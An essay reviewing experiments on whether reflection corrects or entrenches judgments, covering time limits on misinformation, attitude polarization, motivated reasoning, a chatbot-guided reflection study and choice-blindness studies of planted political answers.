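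Their first study, with 1,028 people, used famous cases such as the moon landings and the death of Princess Diana. Time to think made no detectable difference (P = 0.31), perhaps because people had made up their minds about these cases long ago. The second study, with 1,000 people, used a tighter deadline and less familiar theories, such as the claim that ecoterrorists had blown up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Here time to think did help. The coefficients imply that it lowered agreement with the conspiratorial explanations by about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely lowered agreement with the official ones.

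The researchers also asked participants whether small secret groups manipulate world events and whether powerful people hide important information. If the logic of the climate study applied here, those who said yes should have used their time to accept the conspiracy theories. Instead, the quarter of participants most inclined to such views and the quarter least inclined both became better at telling the two kinds of explanation apart, while the middle half did not improve. I would not put much weight on this result, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and the interval for the most conspiratorial quarter is wide, from 0.05 to 0.70.

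A third kind of text raised doubts without making an accusation. One noted that investors had sold BP shares days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Thinking did not help people distinguish these texts from the official account in either study. Insinuation may survive reflection better than an outright claim because it contains no specific story that people could find implausible.

More time may also help people recognise what kind of belief they hold. According to *Call it a conspiracy*, the more people believed a conspiracy statement, the less likely they were to recognise it as a conspiracy theory, but only if they answered quickly. Those who took longer could recognise it, which is a step towards reflective endorsement, though people may accept the label and still keep the belief.

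### A ten-second delay

All of these experiments restricted thinking in one group and left the other unrestricted. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch (2025) tried to increase thinking instead. They studied slippery slope arguments, such as the claim that if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will spend an extra $20 tomorrow and soon be broke. In one study, 501 people rated how logical six such arguments were on a nine-point scale. For half of the participants, the scale appeared only after ten seconds.

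Participants who had to wait gave an average rating of 4.00, compared with 4.49 for those who did not, a modest difference (d = 0.30). The reduction was about one point among conservatives and 0.2 among liberals, but the difference between these reductions was not statistically significant (P = 0.105).

The delay may not have caused the lower ratings. The same participants had read instructions to deliberate and ticked a box promising to do so, because earlier attempts to change how liberals and conservatives think had failed and the researchers wanted a strong manipulation. People who have just promised to be careful may give lower ratings because they think that is what careful people do. The study also included no sound arguments for comparison, so it can't show whether participants got better at spotting bad reasoning or became more critical of all arguments, like the cautious reader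 in the earlier example who rejects true and false headlines alike.

### From seconds to days

The voter's friend wants her to think for ten minutes about something she would normally spend a few seconds on. The experiments with headlines and arguments mostly compare a few seconds under pressure with however long people choose to take. Bago and colleagues say their climate study aimed only to severely restrict deliberation in one group, not to induce it. These comparisons show what people lose when they can't think normally, but not what they would gain by thinking more than usual. The fitted model in *Thinking in Vain* suggests that those gains shrink quickly.

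Even the loss is hard to attribute to thinking alone. A deadline equal to the average reading time leaves slower readers unable to finish, so some hurried answers may be guesses about a headline they had only half read. Unlimited time doesn't guarantee more thinking either. Participants paid a fixed amount for a survey have a reason to answer quickly, and the researchers did not observe what people did with the time. Requiring participants to write down their reasons would make them use the time, but it would change what they do as well as how long they take.

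Few participants believed the false headlines. By the estimates above, unhurried readers in the experiment with the six-second limit accepted about one unfamiliar false headline in eight. Bago and colleagues acknowledge the concern, which they credit to Kahan, that such samples may miss the people most susceptible to misinformation. They suggest using social media advertisements to recruit people who have shared false stories. Most of the samples came from online panels of people who take surveys for money, and the Konstanz sample consisted of students.

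The measurements are also better suited to studying correction than entrenchment, since the 2020 experiment recorded only yes-or-no answers. Sultan and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer but did not analyse the replies. None of these experiments asked people about the same headline or argument again some days later. Bago and colleagues also leave open whether deliberation makes people more willing to accept a correction.

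## Experiments that ask people to give reasons for their views

Some experiments ask people to concentrate on one thing for a set period or to write down their reasons, instead of only giving them more time. People who do this on their own tend to end up with slightly more extreme views than they started with. The effects are mostly small and depend on the instruction and on who receives it. In one pair of Danish experiments, requiring people to give reasons made politicians more biased but seemed to make the public less biased.

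### Ninety seconds of thought

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his co-workers found that people's attitudes can grow more extreme when they think about something without learning anything new. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 psychology students rate fictitious people, each described on a card by four or eight adjectives, from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). The experimenters then chose fictitious people whom a student had rated 3 or 4 points from zero, so that the rating could move either way. The student reread the card, handed it back, and either thought about that person for 90 seconds or spent the time on a general knowledge quiz before rating the person again.

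After thinking, 52% of ratings were more extreme than before, compared with 39% after the quiz. Ratings evidently often become more extreme even when people think about something else. Thinking added 13 percentage points, a difference that is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

Thinking made a difference only when people were described by four adjectives rather than eight. Ratings of the people described by four moved an average of 0.53 points further from zero after thought, and 0.34 points back towards it after the quiz. Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that a short description leaves more room for invention. Someone who has decided that she likes a person adds traits that fit, which is harder to do when the description is fuller. A voter who has just read a headline about a senator she barely knows is in much the same position as the students who read four adjectives.

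The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When the students listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had spent the time thinking did not list more thoughts that fitted their first impression. Tesser and Cowan suspect the measure was at fault, because the students had unlimited time to write and may have kept coming up with new thoughts as they wrote. An earlier experiment by Sadler and Tesser did find more such thoughts among people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner. Tesser and Conlee also found that people's attitudes, including those on political and social issues, became steadily more likely to grow more extreme the longer they thought.

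The students had no party or group to protect when they judged a made-up stranger, so attitudes can harden without identity protection, as the argumentative theory predicts. Attitudes may also harden without new considerations. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people who repeatedly encounter the same thing silently judge it each time, and that this repeated judgment is enough to make their attitude more extreme. If they are right, the voter could become surer that the senator is a crook just by telling herself so for ten minutes.

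Thinking about something and examining one's reasons may have different effects. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, Min (2005) found that mere thought made attitudes to alcohol and food slightly more extreme, while analysing reasons made them slightly more moderate.

### Arguing with the other side

A reflective person who is given opposing arguments may use her time to argue against them. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two studies with a total of 262 students at Stony Brook University in New York. The students gave their views on affirmative action or gun control, rated the strength of four arguments for the policy and four against, and then gave their views again. The arguments came from political parties and pressure groups such as the National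 Rifle Association. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, and warned them that they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

Students rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. This bias was clear among the third who scored highest on a quiz of political knowledge and among those with the strongest feelings, but mostly weak or absent among the least knowledgeable and those who cared least. The more knowledgeable or committed students also spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. In the second study, students listed their thoughts about four of the arguments. They listed more thoughts about those they disagreed with, and nearly all of these thoughts were hostile. Taber and Lodge call this a disconfirmation bias, meaning that people accept arguments that suit them more or less at face value and work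 hard to refute those that don't. Measures of time and effort alone would have made these students look the most thoughtful.

The most knowledgeable students' views also moved apart. According to the fitted model, two of them who started 0.40 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about 0.51 apart after rating the arguments about affirmative action. Views became more extreme among students whose ratings strongly favoured one side, but not among those who rated the two sides evenly.

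Earlier researchers had mostly looked for this kind of polarization and failed to find it. The study usually cited for it, by Lord, Ross and Lepper in 1979, asked participants whether their views on the death penalty had become more extreme instead of measuring the views before and after. Taber and Lodge blame the earlier failures on dull arguments and single-question scales, and they used a six-question scale to detect smaller changes. Even so, some of their estimates are significant only by a lenient test. Taber and Lodge also had no comparison group that gave its views twice without reading arguments in between, so it is hard to tell how much of the polarization came from the arguments and how much from what the students did with them.

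In the second study, half of the students listed their thoughts before giving their final views and half did so afterwards. The order made no significant difference to polarization. The students' views had already hardened while they read and rated the arguments.

### Judgments that last

A judgment can also become entrenched by lasting longer. In persuasion research, elaboration is the amount of careful thought a person gives to a message. In 1995 Petty, Haugtvedt and Smith set out the evidence that attitudes formed with a lot of elaboration last longer and predict behaviour better than attitudes formed with little. They also resist attack better, and getting people to think carefully about relevant information before an attack increases that resistance.

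Chaiken (1980) showed that this can depend on what a person was thinking about. People with a strong stake in an issue changed their opinions slightly more after five arguments from an unlikeable speaker than after one argument from a likeable speaker. People with little at stake were more persuaded by the likeable speaker with one argument. Opinion changes based on the content of the message also lasted longer than those based on the speaker.

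The arguments don't have to be good for this mechanism to work. These findings suggest that a patient who thinks carefully about a surgeon's 90% survival rate, without hearing the fatality rate, would hold her judgment longer than if she had just liked the surgeon. Someone who wants to manipulate people lastingly therefore has reason to give them one-sided material to think about.

A failed attempt at correction may help the manipulator. Tormala and Petty reported in 2002 that people who resist a persuasive attack can become more certain of their original view. Later experiments found this mainly among people who were thinking hard, either because the situation prompted it or because they usually enjoy it. If the voter's friend makes a weak case against the headline and the voter sees through it, she may become surer that the headline is true.

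These findings mostly concern thinking done while people form or defend a view, not while they reconsider one they formed in a hurry. Researchers also disagree on how to measure elaboration. Lindenberger (2025) points out in *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* that some measures try to capture how much people actually thought, while others are subjective, and people can feel they have thought hard about something without having done so.

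### Justifying an answer to someone who disagrees

People who expect to defend a judgment to a critic have reason both to look for its weak points and to prepare a one-sided defence. Researchers in Denmark tested which they do in a study of 889 city councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Everyone saw a table, modelled on Kahan's, that showed how many users were satisfied with each of two suppliers of elder care. One supplier satisfied 83.0% of its users and the other 74.7%, but participants had to calculate this from the raw numbers. When the table labelled the suppliers municipal and private, people were more likely to misread it if the correct answer went against their opinion of private provision. When the labels were A and B, misreading was no longer linked to their opinions.

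Some participants learned beforehand that they would have to write an argument for their answer, suitable for discussing with someone who thought the other supplier was better. The table gives the predicted share of correct answers among people whose opinions the data most strongly contradicted or supported.

| Group | Data most unwelcome | Data most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
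| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |

Members of the public became better at reading data they disliked when they had to justify their answer, while councillors became worse. The councillors' decline was statistically significant, and the public's improvement was marginal (P = 0.09). The two groups also differed significantly in how they responded to having to justify their answer.

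A second experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that the councillors had not made an effort. In it, 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public compared two schools by opening boxes of information on a screen. Having to justify their answer did not change how many boxes people opened, and about three-quarters opened all ten anyway. But councillors who had to justify their answer spent 21% longer looking at the contents, and the public spent 15% longer, although the public's increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups seem to have thought more, and their judgments moved in opposite directions.

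The researchers used their existing data to look for reasons why politicians reacted differently from the public. Greater interest in politics was a poor explanation, because the most politically interested members of the public drove the public's improvement instead of reacting like politicians. Experience in office fitted the data better. The 39% of councillors who had won their first election a year earlier showed no effect, and the increase in bias came from those with at least five years in office. In their written arguments, experienced councillors cited the satisfaction figures when these suited them and otherwise more often argued from something else, such as fairness or staff training.

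These comparisons are exploratory, and nobody assigned people at random to hold office. The results are consistent with Kunda's view that the effect of mental effort depends on the person's goal. An ordinary citizen who has to face a critic may mainly want to avoid a mistake, while a politician's job is to defend positions, and voters punish politicians for changing them.

### Seven minutes alone or with an AI that asks questions

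*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of solitary reflection. The study was done at Google DeepMind, with a final sample of 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each person considered one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring some people to work, study or volunteer to keep their Medicaid health coverage, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. They read a short neutral briefing and rated their agreement with the policy on a scale from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities and rated the policy again. Finally, they discussed it by text for ten minutes with two other people who had done the same activity, and rated it a third time.

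Participants in the control condition watched an unrelated video. A second group wrote their reflections alone, guided by three sets of questions. The first set asked for their current view and the main consideration behind it, the second asked what they knew, didn't know or might be assuming, and the third asked how someone with an opposing view might reason. A third group received the same questions and discussed their views with a chatbot built on Google's Gemma model. Its instructions were not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the person's position, or try to make anyone less extreme.

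The people who wrote alone had read prompts to examine their assumptions and consider the other side, but their views were still slightly more extreme afterwards than those of people who had watched the video. Li and colleagues measured extremity as distance from the neutral midpoint, on a scale of 0 to 3, and the writers scored 0.13 points higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.26, d = 0.14, P = 0.041). The difference would be about the same if one writer in eight had moved one point further from neutral.

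This result is weak evidence by itself. It was exploratory, and Li and colleagues made 18 such comparisons at this stage without correcting for their number. Chance alone would produce about one P value below 0.05. Six were below 0.05, and this result had the highest of the six. It is more believable because it agrees with Tesser's much older findings, which came from different materials and a different kind of participant.

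People who talked to the chatbot scored 0.06 higher on extremity than the video group and 0.07 lower than the writers. Both intervals include zero, so these results don't establish whether an AI questioner prevents the hardening of views that solitary writing may cause.

The chatbot did lead more people to reconsider, as the table shows.

| | Video | Writing alone | AI questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
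| Changed their rating during the seven minutes | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 6.4% | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| Average size of change during the seven minutes | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average size of change from first to last rating | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In the video group, 17.4% of people changed their rating without any prompt to reflect, so only the excess over that rate is evidence of an effect. The excess was roughly 6 percentage points for writing and 13 for the chatbot. By the end of the group discussion, all three groups' ratings had moved by almost the same total amount and, on average, in the same direction. The video group's ratings moved mostly during the discussion, while more of the chatbot group's movement came before it. The difference in extremity between the writing and video groups had also almost disappeared (0.01).

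Li and colleagues don't treat a changed rating as an improvement, because it could mean either that people weighed competing considerations or that the AI steered them. They take the equal total movement as a sign that the AI did not steer people systematically, though they warn that a carefully neutral chatbot might still steer people on other subjects. In their matched example on Medicaid, the person who wrote alone moved from 5 to 4 during reflection. The person who talked to the chatbot admitted to having no idea how the rule would work in practice, and stayed at 5.

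Talking to other people helped only when some of them disagreed. Extremity barely changed in groups that included both supporters and opponents (up 0.04), but rose by 0.32 in groups with no opposing views. After adjustment for topic, starting view and demographics, the rise was 0.23 points larger in one-sided groups, so ten minutes with people who agree seem at least as risky as seven minutes alone. But the one-sided groups formed because too few opponents had signed up for two of the topics, not through random assignment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

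The experiment's main outcome was the quality of the discussions. Groups prepared by the chatbot justified their views more fully and scored higher on a standard index than the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27), and the writers did no better than the video watchers. The gain appeared only in groups with real disagreement. The same Gemma model that conducted the reflections also scored the discussions, but its scores correlated at 0.70 with human raters' scores on the 89 messages that both judged relevant. People who had talked to the chatbot also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents, and a better grasp of their opponents' reasons, than the writers did.

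The participants in Li and colleagues' experiment reflected on their own views after reading a fair briefing. They had not been misled and had no mistake to correct, and the researchers did not contact them again. The results show what a few minutes of reflection do to ordinary opinions, but a manipulated judgment might respond differently.

### Explaining how it works, or considering the opposite

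The chatbot was instructed not to keep asking for reasons for the same position. After a person gave one reason, it could ask how the policy would work step by step, or how someone who disagreed might reason. Both questions are older remedies for bias, meant to stop people from rehearsing a case they already accept.

The step-by-step question comes from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand things. Fernbach and colleagues (2013), in *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, asked people to explain step by step how a policy would bring about its effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. People who listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate, and in an exploratory analysis the listing seemed to make some of them more extreme. Someone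 who supports a work requirement for Medicaid could give as a reason that people should contribute to society, but to explain the mechanism they would have to say who would check the hours and what would happen to a person who was too ill to work but had no certificate to prove it.

The moderating effect has not held up well. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the experiments and did not find it. The results from Li and colleagues point the same way. Of the people who wrote alone, 41.7% admitted in writing that they lacked knowledge of the policy, compared with 21.5% of those who talked to the chatbot. On average, the writers rated their understanding 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale than the video watchers did, yet their positions were more extreme. Li and colleagues did not ask for a step-by-step explanation, so this is not a repeat of Fernbach's experiment, but it shows that people can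 discover how little they know about a policy without becoming less attached to their view. The voter might find that she can't explain how the money reached the senator and still be certain that he took it.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave people evidence on a social issue and told some of them to consider the opposite by asking, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. General appeals to fairness seem to achieve little, since Taber and Lodge's students were biased despite repeated requests to be objective. People who already believe they are being fair can agree to such a request without doing anything differently.

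The voter, when told to consider the opposite, could ask whether she would believe this headline, from this source, if it were about a senator from her own party. She needs no new information to answer, and the question directly addresses her wish for the story to be true, which the headline exploited.

The writers in Li and colleagues' experiment also had to consider the other side, and it did not visibly help them. The wording may explain why. People asked to imagine how an opponent might reason can write a weak version of the opposing case. One opponent of facial recognition, for example, conceded in a single sentence that it probably helps to find missing persons and solve crimes. Asking people whether they would accept the same evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion tests their own standards, and is harder to answer superficially. But the writers answered three sets of questions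 together, so the experiment can't show the effect of any one set, and they had no disputed study to apply such a test to.

Of the written exercises here, the Danish one, which required people to address an argument to someone who disagreed, had the largest measured benefit. It cut the public's gap by 17 points, though that estimate is uncertain. Solitary writing seems to have increased extremity by an eighth of a point, but the two scales aren't comparable. The effect of the Danish exercise also depended on the person, as experienced councillors addressed the same imaginary opponent but tended to argue about something else when the figures were against them.

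## Experiments that plant a judgment and ask people to explain it

People often fail to notice when an experimenter secretly reverses a choice they have just made, and many then explain the reversed choice as if it were their own. In the most thorough study of what happens afterward, people who had argued for a planted political answer still held views closer to it a week later than people who had only read it aloud. These experiments are closer to the voter's situation than the earlier ones, because the researcher knows which judgments came from an outside influence and what each person thought beforehand.

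### How the swap works

Psychologists use the term choice blindness for the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of women's faces. In the procedure described in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. After each choice, the experimenter showed them the face they had picked and asked them to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, however, the experimenter used a card trick to show them the face they had rejected instead. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time.

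*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that participants' explanations for choosing swapped faces, which they had actually turned down, did not differ significantly from their explanations for unswapped faces in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity. A confabulation is an explanation that a person invents but sincerely believes. The swap lets researchers identify confabulations with certainty, because nobody can have had reasons for a choice they did not make.

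In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice.

*Magic on the Menu* describes a later version of the trick, run in a supermarket, in which shoppers tasted two jams or teas and named their favourite. The pots had an opening at each end, so the experimenter could turn one over and serve the rejected flavour when the shopper came back for a second taste. The same article mentions that the face version works better with a live experimenter than on a computer screen, which suggests that some participants stay silent out of politeness or trust in the experimenter.

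Choosing between faces or jams matters little to most people, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg turned to moral opinions in 2012. Participants marked their views on a paper questionnaire, and the researchers covertly reversed some of the answers. When asked to explain the reversed answers, participants accepted more than half of them as their own. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment during a close Swedish general election. They asked people how they intended to vote, gave them a survey on issues that divided the two coalitions, and altered the replies to match the opposing side. People detected no more than 22% of the altered replies.

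### Who notices

Strandberg and colleagues' study of planted political attitudes is the most informative about who catches a swap. Participants corrected about half of the reversed answers. They were more likely to correct an answer when they had been confident of the original and, in the second of two experiments, when the original had been more extreme. Interest in politics made no difference, although the same laboratory had earlier found that it did.

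The second experiment, with 232 participants, included Frederick's three-problem CRT, and each additional correct answer raised the odds of correcting a swap by about half. For a person who was average in other respects, the published coefficients imply a correction rate of about 38% with no problems solved and 68% with all three. Strandberg and colleagues don't know why. High scorers may remember their earlier answers better, or they may have thought through their opinions more thoroughly.

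The headline studies left open whether reflective people who have already been misled recover sooner or defend the mistake better. In this experiment neither happened. Reflective people were better at catching the swap, but among people who accepted a reversed answer, CRT score had no significant effect on how far their opinion then moved.

Motive seems to matter less than one might expect. For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked 136 people at the first presidential debate of 2016 and on the streets of New York to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on various personality traits. Most of the ratings favoured one candidate. The researchers covertly moved most of them towards the middle, and 94% of participants accepted the result and explained their supposed neutrality. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

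Partisans accepted a form that made them look indifferent between Clinton and Trump. Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory predicts this, since it holds that people defend whatever they take their own position to be. If people reasoned mainly to protect their political identity, the partisans should have objected. But accepting a moderate rating threatens that identity less than accepting a vote for the other side would, and people have little reason to resist in a street interview.

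Swaps are hardest to notice when people have no earlier opinion to rely on. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to read pairs of answers written by an AI system and choose the better one. On four trials per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the chosen one and asked the worker to justify the choice. Workers reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

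One worker had picked an answer explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. The answer swapped in for it described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this replacement as specific and accurate.

Some people notice the swap but don't object. About 40% of Wu's participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine people who described the swap in a final questionnaire had not objected to any while they were happening. Some justifications also fitted the worker's original answer instead of the one on the screen. Counting everyone who doesn't object therefore overstates how many people believe the planted choice, and a better test is whether their later judgments change.

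### Whether a planted choice becomes a real preference

Researchers have long suspected that choosing something makes people like it more, but the usual test is unreliable. People rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise, but the first rating is imprecise, so the choice may simply reveal a preference they already had. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains that this problem disappears if the choice does not reflect what the person wanted. A swap meets that condition because the person ends up with the item she just rejected.

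Experiments with faces found that a swap changes preferences, at least briefly. Johansson and co-workers reported in 2014 that people later gave higher ratings to faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and were more likely to choose them when the pairs came up again. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also found a short-term change, but it had disappeared a week later.

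Strandberg and colleagues studied political opinions, which might be harder to move than tastes in faces. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 policy statements on a line from 0 to 100. One statement was that all elementary school students should be offered free homework help. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The application had moved two of them across the midpoint, so that someone who had agreed now appeared to disagree by a clear margin.

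Half the participants, chosen at random, read each statement aloud and said where their mark was. The other half also had to explain why they held that view, while the experimenter listened without arguing. Anyone could change an answer with a button on the screen. A few minutes later, and again about a week later, everyone filled in a paper questionnaire that repeated the statements. The researchers told them about the swap only after the second questionnaire.

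The second experiment repeated the first, and Strandberg and colleagues pooled the two. The table shows how many points opinions had moved towards the planted answer, calculated by adding up the coefficients of their pooled analysis.

| Reversed answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, only read aloud | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted and argued for | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected, only read aloud | 3.0 | 1.5 |
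| Corrected after a request for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |

In the first experiment, answers that the researchers left alone moved by only about 1 point after a few minutes and 2 after a week. In the second experiment, 67% of the manipulated answers that participants had accepted were on the other side of the midpoint a few minutes later, and 47% were still there after a week, compared with 13% and 17% of untouched answers.

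Participants' original answers were, on average, roughly 50 points from the ones the tablet showed. People who accepted the planted answer therefore moved about two-fifths of the way toward it if they only read it out and three-fifths if they argued for it. Strandberg and colleagues think this could be a sensible response to bad evidence. A participant faintly remembers one answer, sees another on the screen, and settles somewhere between them. Arguing for the planted answer gives her more evidence that it is hers.

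People who had argued for the answer also kept a larger share of the change. Over the week, both groups lost about ten points, which was a third of the shift for those who had argued for the answer and half for those who had only read it aloud.

### What the arguing did

The comparison in the table has a weakness. Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to give reasons or not, but people decided for themselves whether to accept the planted answer. In both experiments, those who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the swaps, although the difference was not statistically reliable. Explaining an answer may make some people realise that they don't believe it. If so, those who still accept a swap after explaining it may have been easier to sway in the first place.

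A fairer comparison includes every reversed answer, corrected or not. On that measure, asking for reasons added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, and neither result was statistically significant (P = 0.23 and 0.085). Asking for reasons seems to have had two opposite effects that the average hides: some people noticed the swap and returned to their own view, while others talked themselves further into the planted one.

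I think the entrenchment is real, because initial confidence did not predict how far an opinion moved afterwards, even though it best separated people who caught the swap from those who missed it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since even the pooled estimate of the extra shift from arguing has a 95% interval of about 3 to 16 points.

Among people who accepted the planted answer, those who argued longer did not shift further towards it, though they talked for between 36 seconds and more than four minutes. Among people who corrected it, longer engagement went with a larger shift towards the planted answer. Strandberg and colleagues noticed informally that these participants often started building a case for the planted position before abandoning it, and they apparently remained partly persuaded by that case.

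Part of the effect may be social, since someone who has just defended a position aloud to a researcher might want to appear consistent on the next questionnaire. Strandberg and colleagues mention public commitment as a possible contributor. The second experiment was a well-powered replication of the first, but both came from one laboratory and used samples of mostly young people recruited around a Swedish university.

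In these swaps, the tablet misled the participant about what she herself had said, while the headline misleads the voter only about a senator. The voter may still go through the second half of the process, because once she has told her friend why the story must be true, she has her own arguments to remember as well as the headline.

### Analysing a preference until it changes

Analysing reasons can also change a judgment that nobody has manipulated. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who analysed why they felt as they did about each jam before rating it agreed less with trained experts than students who only tasted the jams.

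In a second study, 243 students chose among psychology courses. Some wrote down their reasons, and others rated how every piece of information about every course affected their choice. Wilson and Schooler concluded that both exercises led to choices further from expert opinion, meaning the opinions of students who had taken the courses. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, *Thinking Too Much*, writing down reasons had the weaker effect and did not significantly change how students rated the courses.

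However, a student who disagrees with a jam expert has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and looked for a standard that came from the participants themselves. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each woman then rated the posters and chose one to take home while no one was watching.

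Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether it was on the wall, how much they liked it and how much they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were about half a point less satisfied on a standardised index (P = 0.02).

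Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't fully explain why they like a painting, so they give reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say that a cat is funny than to say what is good about water lilies. The women found about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the balance of their reasons (an average correlation of 0.93). Once the poster was at home, they stopped analysing it and their usual taste returned.

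One result fits this explanation poorly. Women who analysed their reasons and still took an art poster should have been as happy as women who took one without analysing, but they scored −0.10 on the index, compared with 0.23. With 14 and 19 women in these groups, the difference could be chance. Looking for reasons could also make people less happy with a choice even when they don't switch posters.

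The damage was mostly among women who had taken few art courses, although the difference between them and the more experienced women was not statistically significant. People with settled views tend to think of reasons that match their feelings. Similarly, when answers were swapped, people with confident opinions were more likely to notice.

The jam and poster experiments had tiny samples by current standards, and neither appears to have had a large preregistered replication. Related research also gives some reason for caution. Wilson and colleagues cited work on verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. In the original study, witnesses who described a robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. Later experiments suggested a much smaller effect, and *Registered Replication Report* (2014) then set out to repeat the work with preregistered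 studies. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book by Newell and Shanks, which argues that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate.

The psychologist Loran Nordgren also argues that deliberation adds noise to people's preferences, and that analysing why we like something misleads us (Kellogg Insight, 2010). Noise would push choices in all directions, but the women in the poster study moved towards the humorous posters in particular. I would treat the poster study as a plausible demonstration that reasons can mislead, but not as evidence that they usually do.

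### Endorsing an answer that began as a swap

These experiments pose a problem for reflective endorsement, the test of whether a person would still stand by a judgment after thinking it over. Suppose a participant marks 75, clearly supporting free homework help, but the tablet then shows her answer as 25 and she explains why she opposes the policy. Going by the averages, she would put herself at about 45 a few minutes later and 55 after a week.

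A few minutes after the swap, she could honestly have said that she had thought about her view and stood by it. Yet the swap fits the definition of a manipulative influence almost perfectly. The application chose at random which answers to reverse, so the swap worked equally well whether or not her first opinion was sound. Her endorsement is not evidence against manipulation, because the manipulation helped to produce it.

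A defender of the test can reply that she didn't pass it, because her reflection was uninformed. The test depends on what a person would think with relevant information, and the experimenters hid the most relevant fact, that the answer on the screen wasn't hers.

The reply preserves reflective endorsement as a definition, but it makes the test much less useful to the person who needs it. She can't tell by introspection that she is missing information, because she remembers thinking about the question, and her reasons are as specific and confident as the ones she gives for opinions she really holds. She could read every study of the homework help policy and still not learn how she came to oppose it. The relevant information therefore has to include the history of the judgment, which a manipulator will usually try to conceal.

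The poster study poses a different problem, because nobody hid anything from the participants. The women looked at the posters, thought about their reasons and chose accordingly, but some later stopped liking what they chose. To handle this case, the test must specify when a person has to endorse her judgment, and for how long. Kanwal and Tran's condition on AI systems is based on how dissatisfied a person is when she looks back, so it would detect the problem with the unwanted cat poster. It would work less well for the planted answer, since a participant who has come to oppose homework help has nothing to be dissatisfied about.

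### What disclosure might do

If people keep a planted answer because they don't know about the swap, telling them about it should undo the effect. The studies provide little evidence on this because none asked participants whether they still agreed with the planted answer once they knew where it had come from. In the 2012 and 2013 experiments, the researchers explained the swap soon afterwards and showed people their original answers, but did not measure their opinions after that. In the 2018 experiments, participants learned about the swap after the final questionnaire.

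People who caught the swap themselves are the closest substitute. They knew the answer on the screen was wrong, and a week later they were within 2 points of their original view. But they were more confident to begin with, and most had not spent long defending the planted answer. Those who had engaged with it longer kept more of the shift toward it.

*I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a study in which participants believed they were choosing between options flashed too briefly to see, although their choices were arbitrary. They later gave higher ratings to the options they had supposedly chosen, but only if they believed that they, not a computer, had made the choice. If planted answers work the same way, learning that the tablet produced the answer should remove the part of the shift that comes from people thinking they gave the answer themselves.

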